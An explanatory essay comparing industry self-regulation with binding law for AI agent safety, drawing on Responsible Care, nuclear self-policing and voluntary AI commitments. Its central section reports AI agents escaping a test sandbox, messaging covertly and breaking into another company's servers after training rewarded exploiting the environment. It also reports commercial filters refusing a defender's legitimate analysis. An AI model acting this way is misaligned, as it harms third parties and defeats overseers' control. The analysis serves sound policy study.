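# Industry self-regulation and mandatory rules in setting safety standards for AI agents

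## AI agents, safety standards and the ways of setting them

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions through software tools, with little step-by-step human direction. While a chatbot stops after writing an answer, an agent that runs on the same language model can search the web, run code, edit files, send email and spend money, and it continues until it finishes the task or something stops it. Companies use agents to produce software and run parts of their business, and private users use them for everyday errands.

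A safety standard for AI agents is a requirement for how a firm builds, tests, limits or monitors them, stated precisely enough that someone can check whether the firm complies. People disagree about who should set these standards. Under self-regulation, the firms that build and use agents write the standards and enforce them on themselves, without legal compulsion. A mandatory rule is legally binding and carries a penalty for breach. Supporters of self-regulation argue that the technology changes quickly and that a few companies hold much of the expertise. Supporters of binding rules reply that an agent's failure can harm people who never dealt with the company.

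### Why an agent's safety is hard to specify

In 2025 the AI company Anthropic gave its model Claude a small office vending machine to run, with the task of choosing the stock, setting the prices and making a profit. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) begins its legal analysis with this case. Claude sold novelty metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them, and at one point proposed to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer. A later version did much better in Anthropic's own offices, but at the headquarters of the Wall Street Journal the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. The sums were trivial, but the case is awkward for anyone writing a standard because the failure lay in the whole run of decisions rather than in any single output. Each message would probably have passed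 a filter for harmful content.

A developer can assess much of a chatbot's safety by checking its text. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (2026) contrasts unsafe chatbots, which mostly produce harmful words, with unsafe agents, which may leak private data, overwrite files or make decisions that nobody authorised. Whether it is safe to delete a folder depends on whose folder it is, whether a backup exists and who asked. So a standard for agents has to refer to circumstances outside the model, which differ in every company that installs an agent.

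Agents are harder to test when they can use several tools in sequence. Suppose an agent has permission to read a customer database and to send email. Each permission looks reasonable alone, but by using one after the other the agent can leak the whole database. An agent on a long task may take hundreds of steps, and no tester can try them in every order.

Agents also delegate work to other agents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes systems that create, clone and destroy short-lived agents so quickly that giving each one lasting credentials is unworkable. It also describes the risk that a chain of delegations gives an agent access it should not have. Many firms struggle to track what their agents do. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), a paper on agents in small and medium-sized companies, cites a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an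 industry group, in which 68% of organisations could not clearly tell an agent's activity from a person's.

One company trains the model, another may build the agent around it by choosing its tools and instructions, and yet another deploys it, giving it accounts, data and a task. The developer usually cannot see what permissions the deployer has granted, and the deployer usually cannot inspect the model. Gardhouse and colleagues call this the many-hands problem, and they argue that the European Union's AI Act handles it poorly. The Act assumes that an AI system has clear boundaries when a firm deploys it, that its risks stay fairly stable afterwards, and that each human actor has a clearly defined role. An agent that gains new tools after deployment fits none of these assumptions well.

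### What a safety standard can require

The requirements that recur in proposals and checklists are fairly concrete:

- permission limits, so that an agent can reach only the files, accounts and tools that its task needs
- an identity of its own, with credentials that are separate from the user's and that the owner can revoke
- human approval before high-risk actions, and a way for a person to take over
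- logs complete enough for an investigator to reconstruct what the agent did and on whose authority
- testing before release, including tests in which someone tries to make the agent misbehave
- a reliable means of stopping the agent
- reports of serious incidents to an authority within a fixed time

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) uses several of these to grade official rules on agents, among them limits on tool use and prior authorisation for high-risk operations. *The Integrator Advantage* gives a similar list as the minimum that a smaller company needs, and adds a register of agents that names a business owner and a technical owner for each. Some of these items are much easier to check than others. An inspector can quickly confirm that a register exists, but would need to run a test to find out whether a stop button works against an agent that has already obtained passwords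 to other systems.

Some agent standards address safety, while others let agents from different makers work together by fixing the format in which an agent calls a tool or sends a request to another agent. An agent that follows every communication protocol perfectly can still have permission to delete a company's records. The AI Agent Standards Initiative of NIST, the US government's standards institute, covers both kinds of standard. Its three pillars are industry-led technical standards, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity. Identity serves both purposes, because an agent needs an identifier to connect to anything and an investigator needs the same identifier to trace the agent.

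### Four questions inside one

The choice between self-regulation and mandatory rules combines four questions: who writes the standard, how binding it is, how specific it is, and when it is introduced. The answers can vary independently, and much of the disagreement about regulating agents comes from assuming that they must go together.

Besides companies and governments, industry associations, international standards organisations and panels of experts also write standards. In some industries, a body of firms makes binding rules for its members under the supervision of a public regulator. Independent experts and many interested parties took part in developing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models. The European Commission approved the code, and companies choose whether to sign it.

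Safety standards vary in how binding they are. The same code is voluntary, yet the Commission has said that it will focus its enforcement of the AI Act on whether signatories keep to it. In the United States, *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) describes a June 2026 executive order that invited AI companies to give the government access to new models 30 days before release and expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement. Later that week, the government used export controls to force two of Anthropic's models offline for about two weeks. In those conditions, a company may reasonably give less weight to the word "voluntary".

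A safety rule can be prescriptive, performance-based or management-based, depending on what it specifies. To address the risk that an agent makes a payment its user did not want, a prescriptive rule would state what the firm must do, such as obtain a person's approval for every payment above $500. A performance-based rule would set a result, such as a maximum rate of unauthorised payments, and leave the means to the firm. A management-based rule would require the firm to make its own plan for controlling payments, follow it and document that it has done so. Inspectors can easily check compliance with a prescriptive rule, but the rule may become outdated as the technology changes. A performance-based rule lasts longer but needs a trustworthy measurement, which is hard to get for failures that are rare and severe. A management-based rule requires the least knowledge from the regulator, but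 it protects the public only as well as the firm's plan does.

Many of the existing standards and frameworks are management-based or vaguer. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) reviews the main documents, including ISO/IEC 42001 (the international standard for managing AI within an organisation) and NIST's framework for AI risk, and finds them intentionally high-level. They set out what an organisation should govern and monitor, but not where in an agent's operation to check for approval, how to block an unsafe action, or what records someone would need to replay a disputed one.

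California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, binds the developers of the most capable models but leaves them to set their own safety standards. An analysis for a California Assembly committee noted that a draft of the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" and instead required developers to explain whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation criticized this approach in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025). It argued that a company could lawfully declare that it does essentially nothing about these risks because it thinks them unimportant, and could drop any commitment by publishing a new policy. This describes the minimum the law permits, which may differ from what companies do under it.

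Timing is the remaining question. A rule is early if it arrives before there is good evidence about the harm or the remedy. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (Boddy and Joseph, 2025) proposes rules that would be early in both respects. It suggests measuring an agent's "agency" from its internal workings, along three dimensions: how rigid its preferences are, how independently it operates and how persistently it pursues a goal. Regulators could then require tests before release, set limits for each field of use, and impose a ceiling that no developer may exceed. Boddy and Joseph acknowledge that the measurement still needs empirical validation. The EU's AI Act was early for AI in general but late for agents. The Commission proposed it in April 2021, before agents were in wide use, and the EU has since postponed the Act's obligations for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August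 2028.

Companies can set very specific rules for themselves. After a security incident in July 2026, OpenAI announced in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it expects staff who receive one of its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The EU code is similarly specific about reporting. Signatories have five days to report a cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

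| Standard | Who writes it | Force | Specificity | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, safety plans | Legislature sets the duty; each developer writes its plan | Law | Management-based | Before the July 2026 incident |
| EU code, reporting deadlines | Experts and interested parties, with Commission approval | Voluntary to sign; guides enforcement of the AI Act | Prescriptive | Before the incident |
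| OpenAI's 30-minute rule | The company | None in law | Prescriptive | After the incident |
| Ceiling on agency, as Boddy and Joseph propose | Public authority | Law | Performance-based | Before anyone has validated the measurement |

"Mandatory", "prescriptive" and "early" are different properties of a rule. SB 53 is mandatory but not prescriptive, while OpenAI's pause rule is prescriptive but neither mandatory nor early. If officials cannot know which technical safeguard is right, that is an argument against prescribing safeguards but not against a legal duty to report incidents, which doesn't require that knowledge.

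### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face runs a website where people publish and download AI models and datasets. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's servers, though no one at OpenAI had told them to.

To measure the full hacking ability of several models, OpenAI ran them as agents in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without internet access, and turned off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out attacks. Many of the 898 tasks may have had no solution, since no OpenAI model had ever answered 198 of them correctly. Agents that were stuck began to look for answers elsewhere. They got out of the sandbox through flaws in an internal software service, used that service to exchange messages, and searched Hugging Face for solutions to the test. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin,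 2026) reports that they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories, much of it within 13 hours. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of the damage.

There had been warning signs for weeks. The earliest message between agents dates from 12 May, during training. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the improvised message board and other agents reaching the internet, which they should not have been able to do. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but on-call staff decided to let the evaluation continue. By 4 July the agents had generated so much traffic that the internal service went down. Security staff repaired and rebuilt it, but the people leading that response did not know about the message board or what it implied. The company restarted its tests, and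 by 8 July the agents had reached the internet again.

Hugging Face found the intrusion before OpenAI did. Its monitoring flagged the attack, and its staff contained it and told law enforcement. On 16 July Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) without knowing whose model was responsible. On 19 July an alert at OpenAI led staff to the agents' activity, and the next day they connected it with Hugging Face. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) said publicly that its models were responsible and that its own security team had discovered the activity internally. This is true of OpenAI's network, but the company's later timeline puts the alert three days after Hugging Face's disclosure. The full technical report followed on 26 August, together with an independent investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two research organisations that study the risks of advanced AI.

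OpenAI already had relevant safeguards but had not applied them to these tests. Its customers' agents run under extra instructions, classifiers and automatic review. When OpenAI later repeated the evaluation with its ordinary ChatGPT set-up, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. It also estimated that its monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI produced these figures itself after the event, with the monitoring system it had by August, so they may somewhat overstate the safeguards' effectiveness. They still suggest that the protection was missing because of where the company chose to apply its tools.

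*Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) takes this further. It objects to the words "rogue" and "misaligned" because they draw investigators' attention to the model's behaviour and away from the test's design and management's decisions. The chronology gives this argument considerable support, since it was people who turned off the filters and let the run continue on 27 June. But the model's behaviour also contributed. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment, which no one intended. The case is simpler than most will be in that OpenAI trained the model, built the agents and ran them, so responsibility does not have to be divided among several firms.

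### What each kind of rule would have required

A rule requiring testing before release would have changed little. OpenAI had no plan to release the main model, and the break-in happened during a safety-relevant test. Such a rule might even lead to more tests of this kind. The US federal arrangement had the same gap, since it invited companies to share models before release. Peter Wallich, a former official of the UK's AI Security Institute, told Kahn and Forlini that most existing AI regulation does not cover a company's internal use of its own models.

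A prescriptive rule on testing could have worked. If the law had required monitors on every internal test of an agent with hacking skills, and a halt whenever an agent reached the internet unexpectedly, OpenAI would have had to stop in late May. But someone would have had to write this rule beforehand, and OpenAI, which knew its own systems better than any official, adopted something like it only in August. Prescriptive safeguards can also misfire. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the providers' filters blocked the work because they could not tell a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face turned to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. A law requiring every model to refuse such material would have left the company worse off.

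A performance-based rule needs less foresight. In 2024 a legislator could have written "No agent under test may reach a system outside the firm's control", and OpenAI would have been in breach by 26 May, some six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. But the rule would have had an effect only if the team that saw the breach had told someone with the power to act on it. A management-based rule might have addressed that weakness by requiring the firm to write down who must be told about an alert and who can stop a run. California had a management-based law in force at the time, but it let developers decide what their plans contained, and OpenAI's plan for handling alerts proved too weak.

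The main legal question after the incident was whether OpenAI had to report it. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to tell the state about a "critical safety incident", and New York and Illinois define the term identically. Arnold and Llerena's *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026) examines the definition's four categories. Three require physical injury, death or damage on a very large scale, and so do not apply. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Each condition is arguable here and all must be met, so Arnold and Llerena conclude that a duty to report is "far from clear". KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says more firmly that the law did not require a report and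 that it expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena's reading of the exclusion seems better, because it covers tests designed to elicit deception of the developer, and this one was designed to measure hacking within a closed environment. Even the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in Congress two days after OpenAI's admission, would require reports only of events outside structured testing, as *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out.

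European law comes closer to requiring a report. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that the only part of the definition that could plausibly fit this incident is serious harm to property, which seems to mean physical property. The Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches, but they do not bind the courts. On the ordinary reading, the Act also applies only to models on the EU market, and the model mainly responsible was never put on any market. OpenAI released a second model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, to the public on 9 July, in the middle of the incident. The institute considers that model's involvement the more natural trigger for a report, which would then have to cover the unreleased model as well.

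OpenAI told the Commission before the incident became public, according to EU officials quoted by Euronext. It later voluntarily published far more than SB 53 would have required, which is little more than a date, a reason and a short description. This counts in favour of voluntary disclosure, but by the time OpenAI spoke publicly, Hugging Face had already announced that an AI agent had attacked it, and the police were involved. In a less visible case, OpenAI agents used a dormant German wiki to pass messages for two months in the spring of 2026, leaving about 18,000 posts. Outside researchers discovered the activity, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September, weeks after its leadership had learned of it, according to The Next Web. Nothing was stolen and nobody has shown measurable harm, so it is uncertain which reporting deadline applied, if any.

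## The argument for letting industry set the standards

The case for self-regulation of AI agents rests on three premises:

1. The firms that build and run agents know more about them than officials do.
2. Firms can write and revise a standard faster than a legislature or an agency can.
3. Customers, insurers and the industry's shared reputation give firms a reason to write a good standard and keep to it.

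If firms have the knowledge, speed and incentives to set good standards, industry standards will be better than official ones and will arrive sooner. Knowledge and speed aren't enough without the incentives, because a firm that knows how to make an agent safe, and could do it by next week, may still decide that it isn't worth the money.

### Knowledge and speed

Firms hold much of the knowledge needed to set standards. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, rated twenty mechanisms for monitoring, verifying and controlling AI models while they run. For fifteen of them, at least one major provider already had the underlying technology in commercial use, so an official writing rules about them would have to learn from the companies how the mechanisms work. But Ansari's ratings hold only when the company that runs the model cooperates.

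Older hazardous industries show the same imbalance. After the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in 2010 and killed eleven workers, a US presidential commission found that no government body could match private industry's depth of expertise, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety*. The commission wanted the industry to police itself in addition to stronger public regulation. Superior knowledge is a good reason to let firms choose the technical means, or to make them share what they know, but they may not act on it. In the OpenAI incident, one team saw agents reach the internet weeks before the break-in, and the company let its tests continue.

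Firms can act quickly. OpenAI announced its 30-minute rule soon after the July incident, while the AI Act's postponed obligations for high-risk systems are still not in force. American electricity companies set up a nuclear safety institute in 1979, the year of the Three Mile Island reactor accident. But the chemical industry took five years after the 1984 disaster at Bhopal, India, to adopt a common safety programme in the United States. The industry's announcement that it had replaced the original codes and added a security programme with outside verification appeared only in 2002, in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). An industry's speed seems to depend heavily on how much pressure it is under. A company can also weaken a voluntary standard as quickly as it strengthened it, and anyone relying on the standard would then be better off with a law, which is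 slower to change.

### Customers, insurers and reputation

A company whose agent deletes a client's files will probably lose the client, so it has a reason to prevent such accidents. This incentive works when the person harmed is also the buyer. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that it is much weaker for accidents that hurt outsiders, who can't respond by taking their business elsewhere (a later section covers harm to outsiders and the limits of liability).

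Insurers could fill some of the gap. Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, collects cases in which insurers enforced private safety codes, audited their customers and paid for safety research. In other cases, insurers charged too little to win market share, or rewarded customers for superficial compliance. Trout concludes that insurers could reduce catastrophic risks from the most advanced AI but are unlikely to do so by default. In Trout's view, policymakers would have to design an insurance mandate, which would mean that this part of the argument for self-regulation depends on a law.

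An accident at one company can damage the reputation of a whole industry. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), cite polls in which favourable opinion of the US chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, which killed thousands, hurt companies that had nothing to do with it, because most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another. Nash, who compared the environmental codes of US trade associations, found that such codes emerged only in industries that the public and government distrusted or thought inherently unsafe. Trout expects a serious AI accident to hurt all AI developers too.

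So AI companies as a group have a reason to prevent accidents, but each company decides separately how much to spend on safety.

### The free-rider problem in numbers

Suppose two companies run similar agents, and each can spend $10 million a year on precautions that cut the yearly chance of its agents causing a serious accident from 2% to 0.5%. An accident at either company costs each of them $400 million, because the public blames the whole industry.

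A company that spends 10 on care lowers its accident risk by 1.5 percentage points. This saves each of the two companies an average of 0.015 × 400 = 6 a year. Together they save 12, but the company that paid for the care gets back only 6. The table gives one company's expected yearly cost, including its spending on care.

| | The other company takes care | The other company does not |
|---|---|---|
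| This company takes care | 14 | 20 |
| This company does not | 10 | 16 |

Skipping care saves a company 4, whatever the other company does. Both therefore skip it and bear 16 each, although each would bear only 14 if both took care.

A penalty can close the gap if a company that skips care expects to lose more than 4. Since inspectors will not catch every violation, the fine has to exceed 4 divided by the chance of detection. It must be above 8 if they catch half of all violations, and above 40 if they catch one in ten. Where companies only report on themselves, the chance of detection may be so low that no realistic fine would work.

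The number of companies matters too. With ten companies and the same figures, each bears a cost of 80 if nobody takes care and 30 if everybody does, yet each still saves 4 by skipping care. A company with more at stake may take care even if the others don't. If an accident anywhere in the industry would cost it 700, its own care saves it 10.5, which is more than the care costs, whatever the others do. King and Lenox, drawing on the economist Mancur Olson, expected companies like Du Pont to join a safety programme for this reason.

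Two companies might also cooperate without fines if they deal with each other year after year. A company that cheats saves 4 now, but loses 2 in every later year if the other stops taking care in response. This threat works only if each can see what the other is doing. The example leaves out the losses of people outside the industry, which make care more valuable to society but don't change either company's own gains or losses.

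### A model of safety investment in AI

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyses a more realistic arrangement, in which one provider supplies an AI model and several competing firms build products on it. The example is travel agencies whose chatbot might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The provider first decides how much safety training to pay for, then bargains with each firm separately over an access fee. Each firm then decides how much safety training to add for its own use, and finally the firms compete for customers. Tsoy assumes that only the firms bear the cost of accidents, but the provider still has an interest in safety because it can charge more for a safer model.

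In Tsoy's game a firm's cost per unit of output is

c = a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

Here n is the amount of safety data the provider trains on, and k is the amount the firm adds. The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1 because the provider's general data help less with the firm's particular task. The parameter b reflects how costly accidents are, β reflects how quickly extra data reduce them, and a is the cost that would remain with perfect training.

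Competition generally leads firms to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from its rivals. This supports the claim about customers, at least for mistakes that harm the firm that made them.

The provider, on the other hand, may spend too little on safety. Its safety work benefits every firm, and the firms together would pay for more of it, but each negotiates its own fee separately and the provider captures only part of the value. Suppose the provider charges a flat subscription and has half the bargaining power, and ρ is one half. Tsoy's formulas imply that, as long as the firms still do some safety work of their own, the provider trains on about a quarter of the safety data that would be best for the industry. In this range the firms make up the shortfall, so the finished products are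 no less safe, but each firm pays separately for work that the provider could have done once for all of them.

Tsoy then adds regulation. A minimum standard for finished products raises safety only if it is above the level that firms would choose anyway. The provider does not cut its own spending in response. If auditors instead make the provider do more, the firms cut back by an equivalent amount, so total safety rises only once they have nothing left to cut. If either rule is too strict, firms may stop using the model or the provider may leave the market. Fines for accidents increase safety but reduce profits. A subsidy to the provider would address the collective-action problem directly, at public expense.

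Laufer and colleagues (2025) found that a weak rule could make things worse, using an earlier model with one provider and one firm. Tsoy, who includes competition between firms and explicit bargaining, does not find this effect. The results differ because the models make different assumptions, and neither result comes from observed behaviour, so it would be rash to cite backfiring as a known effect of modest regulation.

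Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks and assumes that regulators enforce every rule perfectly. Tsoy also counts harm to outsiders only when it damages the firm's reputation or leads to a penalty. The Hugging Face break-in falls well outside these assumptions, since OpenAI was running its own agents and the victim was not a customer. The results are more useful for the everyday errors of customer-service agents.

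### Responsible Care

The chemical industry's programme after Bhopal provides a large statistical test of self-regulation without penalties. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main US trade association, adopted Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices. The codes were management-based, so a company had to run a programme for reducing its waste and releases, for instance, but chose its own target. Each company assessed itself once a year and its chief executive signed the result. The association did not require outside verification and, when King and Lenox wrote, had never expelled a member for falling short. One of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law partly explains the lack of penalties, because it often restricts how far competitors may punish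 each other for breaking a collective agreement.

King and Lenox used data on the toxic emissions that US factories must report to the government. The data covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the level predicted from its size and line of business. Responsible Care included 130 of the firms in 1990 and 160 in 1996.

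Large and well-known firms were more likely to be members, as the theory of shared reputation predicts. Firms whose plants were dirtier than expected were also more likely to be members, and these have the most to gain from a respectable label. Members then improved slightly more slowly than non-members relative to their sectors. Improvement sped up across the industry after 1990, but the yearly rate of emission reduction rose by about 11 percentage points for non-members and only about 2 for members.

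King and Lenox are cautious about claiming that members did worse. The difference loses statistical significance when they control for fixed differences between firms, although that test relies on the few firms that joined or left after 1990. Members may also have reported their early emissions more fully, which would make them look dirtier at the start. And the study did not measure accidents, which the codes also addressed. Still, none of the tests showed that members improved faster. Total toxicity-weighted emissions in the industry fell by nearly half over the period, so an association that looked only at its own members, without comparing them with non-members, could easily have believed that its programme was working.

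In the two-company example, Responsible Care corresponds to a penalty for violations that have almost no chance of being detected. King later concluded in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes discipline their members through pressure from outside groups or the threat of regulation, and that the more successful ones often have third parties check compliance.

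### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

After Three Mile Island, US nuclear operators feared that another accident anywhere could end nuclear power. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) takes its title from this predicament and describes the self-regulation that followed as a surprising success. The operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sets standards above the legal minimum, accredits training and sends teams to evaluate every plant. By 2011 it was inspecting 104 reactors at 66 sites every 24 months, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*.

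INPO's inspections are far more demanding than a self-assessment. The teams include experienced staff from other companies' plants, who know where to look. Each plant gets a numerical grade, and the chief executives learn how they compare with their peers. If a plant does not improve, INPO takes the matter to the company's board, and its pressure can lead to a change of leadership or a shutdown, according to slides presented at CSIS, a Washington research institute. Some members resisted INPO during its first five years, and the industry responded by giving it more authority.

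Insurers were part of the design from the start. Reason's *Insuring Nuclear Safety*, written when INPO was new and had an annual budget of $11 million, reports a plan to make eligibility for insurance depend on compliance with its recommendations. The grades later affected what a utility paid for cover. (A later section explains nuclear liability cover itself.)

INPO is backed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which can close a plant. King and Lenox report that INPO had twice shown its findings to the NRC, which then made its own inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown. Rees called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". A plant manager who ignored INPO therefore risked an NRC inspection and a possible shutdown, as well as the disapproval of colleagues.

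INPO also had advantages that a new industry body cannot simply copy. Ellis (2015), in *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry*, lists several from his time as its head: the 26 member companies served different regions and competed little, used essentially the same technology, had few trade secrets to protect, and had all been through the same crisis. Each company could see whether the others took care, and each expected to lose a great deal from anyone's accident. Care also partly paid for itself. Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, quotes an INPO executive who puts the cost of even a simple emergency shutdown at roughly $10 million. Camacho also cites a 1998 MIT study that credited INPO's work with fewer unplanned shutdowns and more time at full output.

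The evidence that INPO caused the improvement is nonetheless weaker in one respect than the evidence against Responsible Care. Every US nuclear utility belongs to INPO, so there are no non-members to compare them with, and it is hard to separate INPO's influence from the NRC's. INPO has also missed serious problems. Lochbaum (2008) pointed to a near miss at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and to long outages at other plants. INPO's standards are stricter than the law, so a plant that breaks the law has already fallen below them. Lochbaum argued that effective enforcement by INPO would have corrected the decline before a plant broke the law.

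Attempts to copy INPO have had to address these differences. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling recommended a similar institute for oil companies in 2011, with audits, sanctions and a possible requirement to report audit scores to insurers. It wanted the institute to be separate from the American Petroleum Institute, which both wrote the industry's standards and lobbied for it. Scientific American's *Safety First* noted that oil companies might need an exemption from antitrust law to police each other, and that rigs vary much more than reactors.

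Even in nuclear power the arrangement is under strain. Camacho found that only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors was in INPO's programme for suppliers. An adviser to one of the others said it was "too early" to commit. Ho Nieh, the chair of the NRC, calls INPO's process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does" and has used the industry's strong safety culture to justify a plan for fewer government inspections. That plan may weaken INPO, because NRC oversight is one of the reasons INPO works.

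Like the nuclear utilities, the developers of the most capable AI models are few and share a reputation, but they compete fiercely and guard their methods. The businesses that deploy agents are far too numerous and varied to inspect each other as 26 utilities did, so an INPO for frontier developers is easier to imagine than one for deployers.

### Self-regulation under the threat of law

Firms often regulate themselves to keep the government from doing it. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, modelled this motive as a game about pollution. Firms first choose how much to clean up voluntarily. Citizens see the result and decide whether to organise and lobby for a law, which takes time and money. If they do, the firms lobby against them, and the lobbying on both sides determines what the law requires. Firms can benefit from cleaning up just enough to keep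 citizens from organising. This may be less than a law would have required, since citizens who accept it save the time and money they would have spent on lobbying.

How strict the voluntary standards firms offer must be depends on how easily citizens can organise to press for a law. If organising is very hard, firms need offer nothing. As it becomes easier, they have to offer more, until satisfying citizens may cost so much that firms prefer to offer nothing and fight the law. Free riding makes it harder to prevent a law through voluntary standards, because each firm would like the others to pay for the effort.

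When firms in this game prevent a law by acting voluntarily, both they and the citizens are better off than if the firms had done nothing and the law had passed, provided that neither side's lobbying has much effect on how well the other's works. This is a real argument for self-regulation, and Maxwell and colleagues use it to defend letting firms coordinate on voluntary limits. The argument depends on a believable threat of regulation, because firms would have no reason to offer limits if the legislature promised never to regulate.

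In a 1998 version of the paper, Maxwell and colleagues tested whether the threat matters in practice by studying releases of seventeen toxic chemicals in US states from 1987 to 1992. No regulation limited these releases at the time, yet they fell by 40%. States where more residents belonged to two large conservation groups had lower releases per dollar of goods shipped, even after adjustment for income and population. In 1991 the federal Environmental Protection Agency asked companies to cut the same chemicals voluntarily, with no penalty for refusing. Releases of these chemicals fell by 42% over the next three years, compared with 22% for the other chemicals on the government's list.

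Maxwell and colleagues read these patterns as responses to the threat of regulation. This is plausible, but there are other possible explanations. Conservation groups have more members in better-educated states, where customers and employees may also care more about pollution, and the agency offered favourable publicity and technical help along with any implied threat. There is also contrary evidence from Stretesky and colleagues, who found, according to a summary in The Society Pages, that neither criminal prosecutions nor companies' own policing had any effect on toxic releases once they accounted for the state of the economy. But they studied the enforcement of existing law, so their work does not directly test whether firms act to avoid a new one.

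A threat of regulation would also help explain the puzzle in the Responsible Care data. A new law would bind every chemical company, whether or not it belonged to the trade association, so all of them had reason to improve after 1990. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may even have affected non-members more, by drawing attention to them.

The public could judge these companies only because the law required factories to report their releases. The government first published the figures in June 1989, four months before the industry adopted Responsible Care. Maxwell and colleagues cite two studies that found that the average reporting company lost $4.1 million in stock market value on the day of publication, and that the companies whose shares fell most later cut their emissions more than others in their industry. Because anyone could now tell a dirty company from a clean one, a company's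 reputation depended partly on its own record and not just on the industry's. California's SB 53 requires AI developers to report incidents, but the reports are too brief for a customer or an insurer to compare one developer's agents with another's.

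## What voluntary commitments by AI companies have achieved

AI companies have made public safety promises to governments since 2023, and researchers have scored how well several sets of documents match those promises. Almost all of the evidence for these scores comes from what the companies chose to publish about themselves.

### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Their promises included attacking their own models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), sharing information about risks, labelling AI-generated pictures and sound, and reporting what their models could and couldn't do. They also promised to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief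 could use to run it. There was no penalty for breaking a promise, and the White House did not set up any way to check whether the companies kept them.

The original text applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company could keep selling its existing models without doing anything new. The September version applied to any model more powerful than the company's own best.

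Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company earned a point if its own public documents from before 2025 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on about three quarters, and the whole team settled the rest.

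The companies scored 53% on average, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which also helps sell the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had arranged to share non-public information with the government.

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, with eleven of the sixteen scoring zero. The paper gives the average for this commitment as both 17% and 22.9%, but 17% must be correct, because no company earned more than two of the three available points and the average therefore can't be above 21%. The score may still understate what companies do, because publishing the details of a security system can weaken it. Some of the sixteen also develop few models of their own, so they have few weights to protect.

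Other scores are too generous. Companies that made no pictures or sound got full marks for labelling them, which raised the average on that commitment to 92%. Meta's work with two child-protection organisations earned it the point for protecting children, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step because the commitment was too vague for a stricter test.

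It is hard to tell whether the commitments changed what companies did. The July 2023 signatories scored 69% on average, and the September group scored 45%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of the most capable models, averaged 74%, against 41% for everyone else. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better. Nobody scored the companies before July 2023, so the study can't separate the effect of signing from existing differences between early signatories and other companies. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme looked successful for a similar reason until King and Lenox compared its members with non-members.

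### Safety frameworks after the Seoul summit

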